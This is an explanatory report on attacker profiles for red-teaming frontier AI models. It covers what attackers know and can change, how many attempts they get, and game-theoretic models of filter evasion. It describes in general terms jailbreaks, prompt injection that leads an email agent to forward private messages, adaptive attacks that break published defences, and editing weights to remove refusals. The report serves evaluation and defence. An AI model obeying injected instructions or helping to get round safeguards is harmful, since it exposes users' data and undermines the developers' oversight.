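# Attacker profiles for testing frontier AI models: knowledge, power, repeated attempts, and the limits of black-box and white-box evaluation

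## What is an attacker profile, and why does a robustness test need one?

An attacker profile describes the person or group that a robustness test assumes is attacking an AI system. It covers what they want, what they know about the system, what they can change in it or around it, and how many times they can try. The idea comes from computer security, where it is usually called a "threat model". It reached AI through research on adversarial learning, the study of machine-learning systems that somebody is deliberately trying to make fail. Companies and governments now test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) by attacking them, and they publish the results as measures of robustness. The meaning of each result depends on the attacker the testers had in mind.

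Suppose a company releases a chat assistant that should refuse dangerous requests, and three people test it on the same list of 100 such requests. Anna spends an hour rewording the requests by hand and gets forbidden answers to 3 of them. Ben writes a program that sends prompts for a week, using the replies to decide what to try next, and gets answers to 40. Carla has a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. She alters them until the model stops refusing, and gets answers to 97. These figures are invented, but gaps of this kind are common in practice. None of the three results is the single correct measure of the system's robustness, and their average would not describe any of the three attackers. Carla also attacked a somewhat different system, because her copy of the model came without the company's filters and she did not need an account that could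 be closed.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) argued in *SoK*, an early survey of machine learning security, that one can measure a system's security only against the goals and capabilities of the adversaries it is meant to withstand. Their example was a program that detects intruders on a computer network. An insider who can inspect the program's detection model is a stronger adversary than an eavesdropper who sees only the network's traffic.

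### The parts of a deployed system

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the London defence institute RUSI, makes a useful distinction between the model and the system. The model is the trained network with its weights. The system is the application a developer builds with that model, including a user interface, safety filters and connections to data.

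A message to a typical chat service passes through several parts of the system in turn. An **input filter**, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, may screen it first. The message is then combined with the **system prompt**, a standing set of instructions written by the company or an application developer. The model's weights turn all of this text into a reply, and they are also a line of defence because training has shaped them to refuse certain requests. An **output filter** may check the reply before the user sees it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks, groups defences by much the same parts of the system and adds a category for those that stop a reply if it turns unsafe while the model is still writing it.

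Many systems also have **tools**. An AI agent is a model that can use them to run code, change files, query databases and keep a memory from one task to the next. Each of these gives an attacker another way in and makes a failure more harmful, so a good test result for a chat model is a poor guide to how robust the same model is when it can use email and a command line. Research has been slow to cover these risks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with the agent's inputs, and 4.7% with failures at the point where the agent acts, such as misuse of its tools.

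Finally, the company can use **account enforcement**, which means watching for suspicious use and suspending or banning the customer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards that stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, safeguards that keep would-be attackers from getting access, and maintenance that keeps both effective as new attacks appear. Here, **safeguards** means all of these, from refusal training to bans.

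### Attacks, and how testers count them

A **red team** is a group that attacks a system to find its failures before a malicious attacker does. Testing a large number of ordinary inputs can miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random, so a test has to search for them too.

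Two kinds of attack recur throughout the field. In a **jailbreak** a user gets the model to break its own safety rules, for instance to explain something it should refuse to explain. In a **prompt injection** a third party hides instructions in material that an agent reads on its user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who may lose private data or find that the agent has sent messages in his name. These attacks are possible because, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its taxonomy of attacks, language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so that text meant only as data can act as a command. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" for instructions that come from the user.)

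The common measure of both is the **attack success rate**. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) uses the simplest definition, in which each harmful request is submitted once, a judge (here another language model) marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that, despite its name, the rate usually measures the share of the attacker's *goals* that succeed, however many attacks each goal took. They took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a success rate of 0.31 on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat with one reply to each prompt. They drew 50 replies to each unaltered prompt and counted a success if any of the 50 qualified, which gave a rate of 0.83. The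 increase did not come from a better attack, though some of it may have come from using a different judge and a setting that makes replies more varied.

The judge's errors can also make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true attack success rate, and the judge correctly flags a share T of successful attacks and wrongly flags a share F of failed ones, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on one system, the measured rate is 0.60. With T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 on the other, it is 0.46.

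How much a low attack success rate tells us depends on whether the attacks were static or adaptive. A **static attack set** is a fixed list of known attacks, run unchanged against every system. An **adaptive attack** changes in response to the particular defence it meets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks broke most of them at rates above 90%. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text an agent reads, static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of test scenarios, while an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. It used 7,826 harmful requests and found that static attempts to disguise them almost never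 worked any more, while most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over many rounds. A score on a static set therefore measures robustness only against an attacker who reuses known attacks and doesn't adapt when they fail.

### The four entries of a profile

Carlini and colleagues say a threat model should state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) separates computational effort from the constraints on what an attacker may change. This report keeps that separation because two attackers with the same powers may have very different amounts of money and patience. Its attacker profile has four entries: goal, knowledge, power and attempt budget.

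The **goal** includes a definition of success, which can heavily affect how hard an attack is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A careless definition can also make a test meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity.

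**Knowledge** is what the attacker can learn about the system, and the usual labels give it in three broad grades:

- With **black-box access** a person can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. Every customer of a chat service has it.
- **Grey-box access** adds partial inside information, such as the probabilities behind each word of the reply or the design of a filter. An outside evaluator may get this under contract with the developer.
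- **White-box access** means that a person can read the weights, the internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to a reply) and the gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. The developer's own staff may have it, and so does anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights.

**Power** is what the attacker can change. NIST lists four kinds for generative AI: sending queries, altering documents or web pages that the model will read, altering training data, and altering the model itself. Attackers with more knowledge often have more power too, but a profile lists the two separately because an auditor may be allowed to read the weights but not modify them. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can do both. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), one such attack on small Llama models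 with added safeguards made harmful requests succeed three to five times as often as they did with no attack.

The **attempt budget** is the number of tries an attacker gets before money, time or detection stops them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares jailbreak techniques and gives competing techniques of the same type an equal number of queries, because queries cost money and a long run of suspicious ones may get the sender noticed. The entries already named also determine whether an attack can adapt, since adapting requires some knowledge of how the last attempt went and enough budget for another.

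Here are two profiles, both of people with black-box access.

| | A subscriber who wants weapons advice | A thief who targets an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A correct and usable answer to a forbidden question about chemical weapons | The agent forwards a stranger's private messages to him |
| Knowledge | The replies and refusals he receives | Replies from the same agent on his own account, and its public documentation |
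| Power | Writes prompts under his own account | Writes an email that the victim's agent will read; cannot touch the victim's prompts |
| Attempt budget | A few hundred prompts, fewer if the company closes his account | Long rehearsal on his own account, then perhaps one or two tries against each victim |

The same safeguard can matter much more to one of these men than to the other. A ban threatens the subscriber, because his failed attempts pile up under his own name. The thief's email arrives through the victim's account, so closing that account would punish the victim. Training the model to refuse chemistry questions doesn't stop the thief either, because forwarding a message is a normal task for an email agent. Success is also measured differently, as the share of forbidden questions answered for the subscriber and the share of test scenarios in which the agent obeys the planted instruction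 for the thief.

### Claims that someone could check

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, claims such as "our model is robust to jailbreaks" are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. A company that never said which attackers it meant can dismiss any successful attack as outside the intended use. If it meant every possible attacker, Carla can refute the claim in an afternoon by editing the weights. An experiment could test a claim that includes an attacker profile, such as "no user with black-box access and 1,000 prompts per request can get usable answers to more than 2 of these 100 requests". The AI Security Institute likewise recommends that developers name the threat actors they have considered when they state what their safeguards must achieve.

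An attacker profile also limits what critics can claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break the defence, because the defence was never claimed to stop it. Such an attack may still show something important, that the threat model was too narrow to be of much use.

The label "black-box" does not fully specify an attacker profile. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* allows its attacker one submission per request. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also describes a black-box attacker, but allows multiple queries and counts partly harmful answers as successes. Both papers report an attack success rate, but comparing the two rates would be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, an analogy used by Chouldechova and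 colleagues.

Whether a test should limit the attacker's budget depends on its purpose. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, as is standard in security research, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. That seems right for judging a new defence, and an attacker with ample resources is still an attacker profile. It is less useful to someone choosing between products. Davies reported that testers had eventually jailbroken every system they examined, so a test with no limit on effort would have given them all the same result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead fixed the goal, reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reach it. The costs for four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold.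 For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many different harmful requests, below an estimated $14,000.

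## How does game theory model an attacker and a defender?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. It suits security because attackers respond to defences, so a defence that works one month may fail the next. Researchers first applied it to machine learning mainly by studying spam filters. A spam filter is much simpler than a chat assistant because it only sorts messages into two classes, and a spammer succeeds when his message lands in the wrong one. This simplicity lets researchers calculate how much an attacker gains from each piece of knowledge and each extra attempt.

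### A game with two filters

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and **payoffs**, which are numbers that measure how good or bad each combination of actions is for each player. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity Tasks* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) describes the usual version for machine learning, in which one player builds the classifier and the other tries to make it make mistakes. All attackers count as one player, however many there are.

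Suppose a company can screen requests to its chat model with filter A or filter B. Each filter misses a different trick. Trick 1 gets past A but not B, and trick 2 gets past B but not A. An evasion costs the company 10. Running both filters stops both tricks, but together they wrongly refuse so many honest requests that the company loses 6, whether or not anyone attacks. (A single filter, to keep things simple, refuses no honest requests.) The attacker has one attempt. With these invented numbers the company's losses are:

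| | Attacker uses trick 1 | Attacker uses trick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 | 0 |
| Filter B | 0 | 10 |
| Both filters | 6 | 6 |

A player's **best response** is the action that gives that player the best result, given what the other player does. If the attacker knows that the company runs filter A, his best response is trick 1, and the company loses 10. In a **Nash equilibrium**, each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only its own action. No single cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the company runs A, the attacker's best response is trick 1. The company's best response to trick 1 is B, and the attacker's best response to B is trick 2.

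The company can do better by choosing a filter at random. If it tosses a coin to decide which filter screens each attempt, either trick works half the time and the expected loss is 5. This holds even if the attacker knows about the coin toss, as long as he cannot see the result before he acts. If he also picks his trick at random, neither side can do better by changing strategy, so this is the equilibrium. Against one attempt, the coin toss (5) is better than running both filters (6), which is better than using a single filter that the attacker knows about (10).

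Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a far larger game, in which the defender can use any rule for flagging behaviour as an attack and is penalised for each false alarm. They find that she generally has to randomise here too, because an attacker who knew her exact rule would evade it. However, she loses nothing by using only rules that flag any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than some threshold, with the threshold drawn at random. With *n* possible patterns of behaviour there can be 2ⁿ different rules, but only *n* + 1 of this kind.

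### A spammer who knows everything about the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives the attacker complete information. The spammer knows how the filter weighs every word and how harmful each kind of mistake is to the filter's owner. The filter is a common type called naive Bayes. It uses past email to give each word a weight based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate messages. It then adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

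In the simplest experiment, the spammer gains 20 units of utility when a message gets through and loses 1 for each word he adds to disguise it. He finds the fewest words that will bring the score down to the threshold and adds them if there are fewer than 20. Otherwise, he leaves the message alone. For example, if a message scores 6 points above the threshold and the most innocent-looking words each lower the score by 1.5, he adds four words and loses 4 units.

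The filter's owner can do the same calculation. For each incoming message, the improved filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as that message, and adds their probabilities to the chance that it is spam. The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all of them after it. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

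The good result of 93 is weak evidence of how the replacement filter would perform against a spammer who has noticed the change. The model's spammer assumes that the defender doesn't know he exists, so he adapted his disguises to the ordinary filter and never responded to its replacement. The second filter therefore faced only a static attack.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other, with the spammer using a simplified copy of the current filter. The game never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words that the spammer added to make spam look legitimate became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look legitimate again. The researchers proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where every disguise is either impossible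 or costs one unit, but calculating one is usually infeasible because there are so many possible filters.

### A spammer who has to experiment

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their spammer has what this report calls black-box access, meaning he can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. He starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, and he wants to find the version of his sales pitch that gets past the filter with the fewest changes.

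For spam filters that add up word weights, a spammer can provably find, by querying the filter, a version of his message that gets through with at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed. The number of queries stays manageable as the vocabulary grows. He doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, or even find out whether a particular word can ever affect its decision, which is computationally intractable in general.

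In practice, the search did better than the proof guarantees. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each 1,000 times with each of three word lists. In every combination of filter and list, the median evasion needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000, with a list of 1,000 words, to 261,000, with a dictionary of 23,000. Dasgupta and Collins put it at "a few thousand", which is too low. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

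So the spammer who starts out ignorant of the filter's weights ends up almost as well off as one who can read them, but he needs more attempts to make up for the missing knowledge. A test that gives an attacker black-box access and only a few queries therefore limits both what he knows at the start and how much he can learn, and the limit on queries may matter more than the limit on access.

The numbers can't safely be applied to a frontier model. The filters in the experiment were simple, gave the same answer to the same message every time, never changed during the attack and never closed the test account. Lowd and Meek left open how well their method would work against a filter that gives noisy answers or is often retrained.

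### When the defender has to move first

A company normally releases its safeguards, and attackers then study them. Game theorists call this a **leader-follower** or **Stackelberg game**. The leader commits to an action, and the follower observes it and chooses a best response. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models the owner of a spam filter as the leader.

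Write *w* for the settings of the filter and *x* for the messages after the senders have altered them. Let D(*w*, *x*) be the defender's cost, which rises with every misclassified message, and A(*w*, *x*) the attacker's cost, which rises when the filter blocks his messages and also when he has to change them a lot. The defender then has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

- Inner level: for given settings *w*, the attacker picks an *x* that makes A(*w*, *x*) as small as possible. Call the set of all such best responses R(*w*).
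- Outer level: the defender picks the *w* for which the largest D(*w*, *x*), among all *x* in R(*w*), is as small as possible.

The word "largest" is needed because several responses may be equally good for the attacker, and a careful defender prepares for the one that hurts her most.

The company with two filters can do this in a minute. It works out its loss from the attacker's best response to each option (10 for A, 10 for B, 6 for both and 5 for the coin toss) and chooses the option with the smallest loss. A real filter has thousands of settings that can take any value, so nobody can list the options. The two-level problem is NP-hard even in its simplest form, where everything is linear, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer got around this by restricting the attacker's costs to smooth functions of a certain shape. The inner problem then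 reduces to a set of equations, and standard software can find a good solution, though not always the best one.

Moving first has some advantages for the defender too. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi point out in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that she can build the filter around features that are hard to fake, which makes every later attack harder.

The follower in this model is an **omniscient attacker**, who knows everything about the defence before choosing an attack. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) considers this assumption usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their security. When the defence is random, "everything" could mean the odds of each defence or the defence actually in use. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025)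 notes that a follower may in theory observe the leader's odds, but in practice more often sees only the action she took. In the two-filter game, the company loses 5 to an attacker who knows the odds and 10 to one who can see which filter is running before he chooses his trick. An attacker profile that grants "full knowledge of the defence" should specify which of these it means.

The alternative is to assume that both players move at once, neither seeing the other's choice. Brückner and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before it is reasonable to expect an attacker to play a Nash equilibrium of such a game: the moves are simultaneous, both players know each other's costs and options, both act rationally, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and the players aim for different ones, either player may do arbitrarily badly. A deployed chat model fails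 the first condition because any customer can probe it before attacking. The leader-follower game describes this situation better, even if its follower knows more than most real customers could find out.

### Does the attacker want what the defender fears?

In a **zero-sum game** one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender can then ignore what the attacker wants and choose the defence whose worst case is least bad, a strategy called minimax. In a **general-sum game** the players' interests conflict without being exact opposites.

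Most real conflicts are general-sum. Brückner and Scheffer observe that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking honest mail. A spammer would not rewrite an advertisement to pass the filter if nobody would buy the product from the new version, whereas the attacker in a zero-sum model would.

Minimax can cause avoidable losses when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose trick 2 garbles a request so badly that the answer is useless to the attacker. He will never use that trick, so the company can run filter B alone and lose nothing. A company that assumed a zero-sum game would still count trick 2 as a loss of 10 and toss a coin to choose its filter. The attacker would then use trick 1 and succeed half the time, and the company would lose an average of 5.

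Brückner and Scheffer compared the two assumptions on four collections of email, training each filter on older messages and scoring it on later ones. One version of their filter assumed that senders only want their mail delivered, and the other assumed an attacker trying to do the most damage. The first did significantly better than the second in 48 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The second was still better than an ordinary filter that ignored attackers, by 50 to 8. But the senders of this email had never seen any of these filters, so the test shows which assumption best fits how spam changed over the years, not which filter would keep working longest against someone determined to beat it.

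Some departures from zero-sum payoffs don't change the best strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues model a defender who loses from false alarms and an attacker who gains nothing from them. The attacker can't change that loss, so he behaves just as he would in a zero-sum game, and they prove that the two games are equivalent. The 6 that our company loses by running both filters is the same sort of loss. The zero-sum assumption is wrong when it leaves out something that affects the attacker's choice, such as a ruined sales pitch. Their result also requires that the attacker keep his reward even when caught. They note that this fits a malicious app that does its damage before the app store removes it, but not spam that the user never sees.

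### The price of preparing for a stronger attacker

One can measure how much a defender gives up by preparing for too strong an attacker. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) defined two attackers of different power. The **free-range attacker** can change each feature of a malicious item to any value within its normal range. The **restrained attacker** can only move an item part of the way towards a typical innocent one, because large changes would destroy the item's usefulness to him. The further apart the two items are, the smaller the share of that distance he can cover. For each attacker, the researchers trained filters against milder or more severe versions of the attack.

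They then attacked the filters by moving each malicious item a set fraction of the distance towards a randomly chosen innocent one. This attack matched neither model exactly. The table shows the share of pages that each filter classified correctly in a collection of spam and honest web pages. The figures for the ordinary filter are averages of two runs.

| Filter | No attack | Moved 50% | Moved 70% | Moved 100% |
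|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 65% | 52% | 43% |
| Prepared for the strongest restrained attack | 82% | 75% | 67% | 48% |
| Prepared for the strongest free-range attack | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Preparing for the restrained attacker lowered the filter's score by 5 percentage points when nobody attacked and raised it by 15 when spammers moved their pages 70% of the way. Preparing for the free-range attacker lowered the score by 26 points when nobody attacked. That filter was the best of the three only in the last column, where every spam page exactly matches an honest page in every feature the filter measures. Few spammers would want to send such a page. The unchanging 61% also suggests that this filter was giving every page the same label, which would make it robust only in the way that a chat model that refused every request would be.

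How much preparing for an attack hurts performance when none comes depends on the data. On a collection of ordinary email, where spam and honest messages are easier to tell apart, the strongest free-range preparation lost about 6 points with no attack and gained 12 when the spam moved 70% of the way. For a chat model, the closest equivalent of overlapping classes is a subject in which honest and malicious users ask nearly the same questions. On such a subject, preparing the model for a very powerful attacker would probably make it refuse more honest requests.

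### Language models as players

Recent work has turned these games into training methods, with one language model writing attacks and another learning to answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game and proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to any prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If some prompt led to replies with a negative expected score, the defender could do better by refusing it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the spam game of 2004 never did, and it covers only harm that the scoring detects.

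*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) rejects the zero-sum assumption for this kind of training, arguing that the attacker's and defender's objectives are not perfectly opposed. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) models a whole conversation as a leader-follower game. In each round, the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. Declining a request while offering something safer avoids immediate failure, but it also gives the attacker another turn.

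*MAGIC* (2026), which trains the two models in a sequential game, raises a further objection. The zero-sum theorem guarantees only that replies to a prompt are safe on average, so a few could still be dangerous. *MAGIC* offers a theorem under which every reply the defender might give is safe. This difference matters a great deal when an attacker can resend the same prompt until he gets the reply he wants, though it hardly matters if he can ask only once.

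### A second attempt changes the best defence

Suppose the attacker in the two-filter example gets a second attempt, and the company loses 10 in total if one or both attempts succeed. If the company picks a filter at random again for each attempt, each attempt fails with probability ½ and both fail with probability ¼. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability ¾, and the expected loss rises from 5 to 7.5, while running both filters still costs 6.

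The company could also toss its coin once, in secret, and keep whichever filter comes up. This works as well as tossing it every time if the attacker has only one attempt, but it is useless against two attempts because the attacker can try both tricks, one of which must work.

| Defence | Loss against one attempt | Loss against two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, known to the attacker | 10 | 10 |
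| One filter, drawn secretly and then kept | 5 | 10 |
| A filter drawn at random for each attempt | 5 | 7.5 |
| Both filters | 6 | 6 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts he gets. Keeping the choice of filter secret is worth 5 to the company against a single attempt. With a second attempt, the attacker can find out by experiment which filter the company chose, as the spammer in Lowd and Meek's work did on a larger scale. The company should then stop relying on secrecy and tolerate the wrongly refused requests.

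That conclusion assumes that an attack is certain. The company pays the 6 for running both filters in any case, but loses the 7.5 only if somebody attacks. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the random filter costs 7.5*p* on average against two attempts, and running both filters is worth it only when *p* is above 0.8.

Experiments with real classifiers confirm that repeated attempts can defeat a random defence. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied image classifiers that add random noise to each picture before judging it. An attacker who kept submitting the same picture eventually succeeded by chance, while a version with fixed noise gave him the same answer every time. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but their attacker only repeats himself. Against such an attacker, our company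 would do better to keep one secret filter, with an expected loss of 5 instead of 7.5. Against an attacker who switches tricks, it would do better to choose filters at random. Fixing the noise also reduced accuracy in some cases. When the attacker tailored his pictures to the defence, one of the three defences they studied still classified 88% correctly with random noise but only 67% with fixed noise, although rotating through just three noise patterns restored the lost accuracy.

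The example favours the defender in one respect, because it includes no trick that beats both filters. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often construct a single input that works against most of a defence's random variations by testing it on a moderate number of them. If our attacker found such an input, a defender using the random filter would lose 10 at the first attempt. A defender running both filters would lose 16, with 10 for the evasion and 6 for the honest requests refused.

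## What can attackers know, and what can they do?

Lowd and Meek's spammer could find out only whether a message got through, and the message was the only thing he could change. Someone attacking a frontier AI system may know and control a good deal more. Researchers have been sorting the possibilities since 2006, when Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

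### Twenty years of taxonomies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) extends the 2006 taxonomy and classifies attacks by three properties. "Influence" separates attacks that alter the training data from those that only probe the finished system. "Security violation" is the kind of damage: harmful items get through, the system makes so many mistakes that nobody can use it, or private information leaks out. "Specificity" is whether the attacker needs one particular mistake or can use any mistake. In an attacker profile, influence belongs under power and the other two under the goal. The paper discusses knowledge separately from these properties, as information about the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data.

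Papernot and colleagues divided attacks by whether they happen during or after training. They also distinguished attackers who can read the training data, and so build an imitation of the system to practise on, from those who can write to it and so corrupt the system itself. Their most powerful attacker can tamper with the learning algorithm.

NIST issued its first draft taxonomy in 2019 and withdrew it in 2023 in favour of its current series. The 2025 edition, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats generative AI separately from older predictive systems. It adds an attacker goal for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use and is the goal of every jailbreak.

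The taxonomies define the same terms differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attacker white-box if he has some information about the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call someone who has the weights but not the training data grey-box. Carla, who attacked her own copy of a chat model, is therefore white-box in the first taxonomy and grey-box in the second.

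Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, avoid the problem by describing an attacker as a set of switches. One lets the attacker see the model, another lets him insert material into its training, and another lets him insert material when the model is in use. This makes it easier to prove theorems but, as they acknowledge, leaves out every attacker with partial inside information. For example, no switch represents knowledge of how a company's filter works.

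### What an attacker can know

A filter that only accepts or blocks reveals at most one bit per answer, so *n* answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. If the filter's threshold could take any of a million values, an attacker would need at least 20 answers to be sure of finding it.

A chat model reveals more because the user sees a full reply. A refusal in the model's own words suggests that its training stopped the request, while a stock error message suggests that a filter did. A partial answer shows the attacker that he is making progress.

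Some developer interfaces also return **output probabilities** for each word, which help an attacker by revealing small improvements. If a change to a prompt raises the chance of a forbidden answer from 0.1% to 2%, the reply will almost certainly still be a refusal, but the probabilities will show the attacker that the change helped.

An attacker may also know the **design of the defence**. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* distinguishes an attacker who has a shortlist of possible defences, one who knows which defence the system uses but not its settings, and one who knows the settings too. It reports that none of the attacks in 83 recent papers on image classifiers used any of this information. That is a large gap, since an attacker who learns nothing about a defence can hardly adapt to it.

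Attackers' knowledge of the **training data** also varies. They may have the exact examples the developer used, other examples from the same source, or only unrelated data. For a chat model, even a rough description of the training data could help an attacker. Villa and colleagues point out that safety training often covers only a few common languages and formats, while the model can process many more.

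Finally, he may have the **weights**, which let him run the model himself and see every probability. But having the weights does not give him everything else on this list. People who download an open-weight model rarely get its training data, and Carla did not get the company's filters.

### Which attacker knows more?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum give "knows more" a mathematical definition. They treat each source of information as a function that takes a question *x* from the attacker and returns an answer. Source A **dominates** source B if some efficient program *f* can turn any answer from A into the answer that B would have given:

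f(A(*x*)) = B(*x*) for every *x*.

Knowing an image classifier's weights dominates knowing its output probabilities, because anyone with the weights can run the classifier to get the probabilities. Knowing the probabilities in turn dominates knowing only the label ("cat"), because the label is the most likely class but doesn't reveal whether its probability was 51% or 99%. Similarly, knowing that a filter has one of three designs dominates knowing that it has one of ten, provided the ten include the three.

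Fenaux and Kerschbaum separately order attackers' knowledge of the model, the data, the training method and the defence. Together, the four orderings give a **partial order**, in which some pairs of attackers can be ranked and others cannot. One attacker certainly knows more than another if he is at least as high in all four orderings and higher in at least one. Often neither attacker in a pair meets this condition.

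Suppose a company runs a closed chat model behind a secret filter. Dana has stolen a copy of the weights but knows nothing about the filter. Emil used to work on the filter and remembers its design, but he can only access the model by sending prompts, like any other customer. No program can derive the filter's design from Dana's weights, or the weights from what Emil remembers, so neither attacker dominates the other. Dana is the greater threat to the service if the model's own refusals stop most harmful requests, and Emil is if the filter stops most of them. The usual labels, white-box for Dana and grey-box for Emil, wrongly suggest that she is always the stronger attacker. A third person with both the weights and the filter's design would dominate both.

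Where one attacker does dominate another, his best possible attack is at least as good, because he can always ignore his extra knowledge. The attacks that researchers have actually tried need not follow the same order. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled these results for attacks on undefended classifiers of everyday photographs:

| What the attacker had | Share of pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| The label for each picture he submitted | 99% |
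| The probabilities for each picture he submitted | 99% |
| The weights (four attacks) | 96% to 100% |
| The training data and method and a list of likely designs, but no access to the model (three attacks) | 72%, 80% and 93% |

The attack that used only labels did better than some of the attacks that used the weights. The weights may still be useful, because these classifiers had no defences, so nearly every attack worked and extra knowledge could add little. The attacks also changed the pictures in different ways and by different amounts. In one of the studies in the last row, the classifiers got about a quarter of the pictures wrong before any attack, so that row needs a further correction. The three attackers in that row had the same information, so the spread from 72% to 93% must come from something else, such as the quality of the attack or how much of the picture it could change. A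 fourth attack of the same kind, with results for only one classifier, reached only 19%.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic guide to how much a defender should assume attackers know is **Kerckhoffs's principle**, named after a nineteenth-century cryptographer. In Huang and colleagues' version, the security of a system should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because a defence that depends on a secret fails once the secret gets out. Cryptographers therefore assume that the enemy knows the encryption algorithm, and rely on a key that they can keep secret and, if necessary, replace.

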